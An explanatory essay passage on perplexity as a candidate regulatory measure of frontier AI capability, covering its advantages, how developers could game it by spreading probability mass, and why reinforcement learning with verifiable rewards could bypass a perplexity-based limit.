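A model that gives each word that actually comes next a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower is better, and a model that correctly predicted every word with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

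Perplexity has some advantages as a measure. A company can calculate it for any text without timing people or writing puzzles, and it has no obvious ceiling at the human level. Like the time horizon, it does not depend on how fast a model runs. Two models that assign the same probabilities to a text have the same perplexity, even if one takes a thousand times as long over each word.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would lead companies to use more reinforcement learning.

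A company could easily game the measure. Suppose a model gives every actual word in a text a probability of 0.9, for a perplexity of about 1.11. Its developer could halve all its probabilities and spread the other half thinly over thousands of other words. The perplexity would double to about 2.22 and the model would seem much weaker, but its first choice of word would not change. Regulators could try to detect this trick, but companies would have a strong incentive to find others.

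The objection about reinforcement learning is more fundamental. RLVR rewards right answers rather than accurate predictions of text, so a company that had reached the limit on perplexity could keep improving its models that way. Yue and colleagues trained a small model that nearly tripled its score on new problems when given one attempt at each, though they found no sign that it could solve more problems overall. A limit based on perplexity could miss such gains, which matter a great deal when each attempt takes a lot of time or money.

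Perplexity would be more informative about technology if it were measured only on the words that report an experiment's result, and if the model had to predict them before anyone ran the experiment. Engineers could use a model that did this well to identify prototypes that would fail and avoid building them. Average perplexity over ordinary text hardly measures this ability, because grammar and context are enough to predict most of the words in a laboratory report, without any information about whether the device worked.
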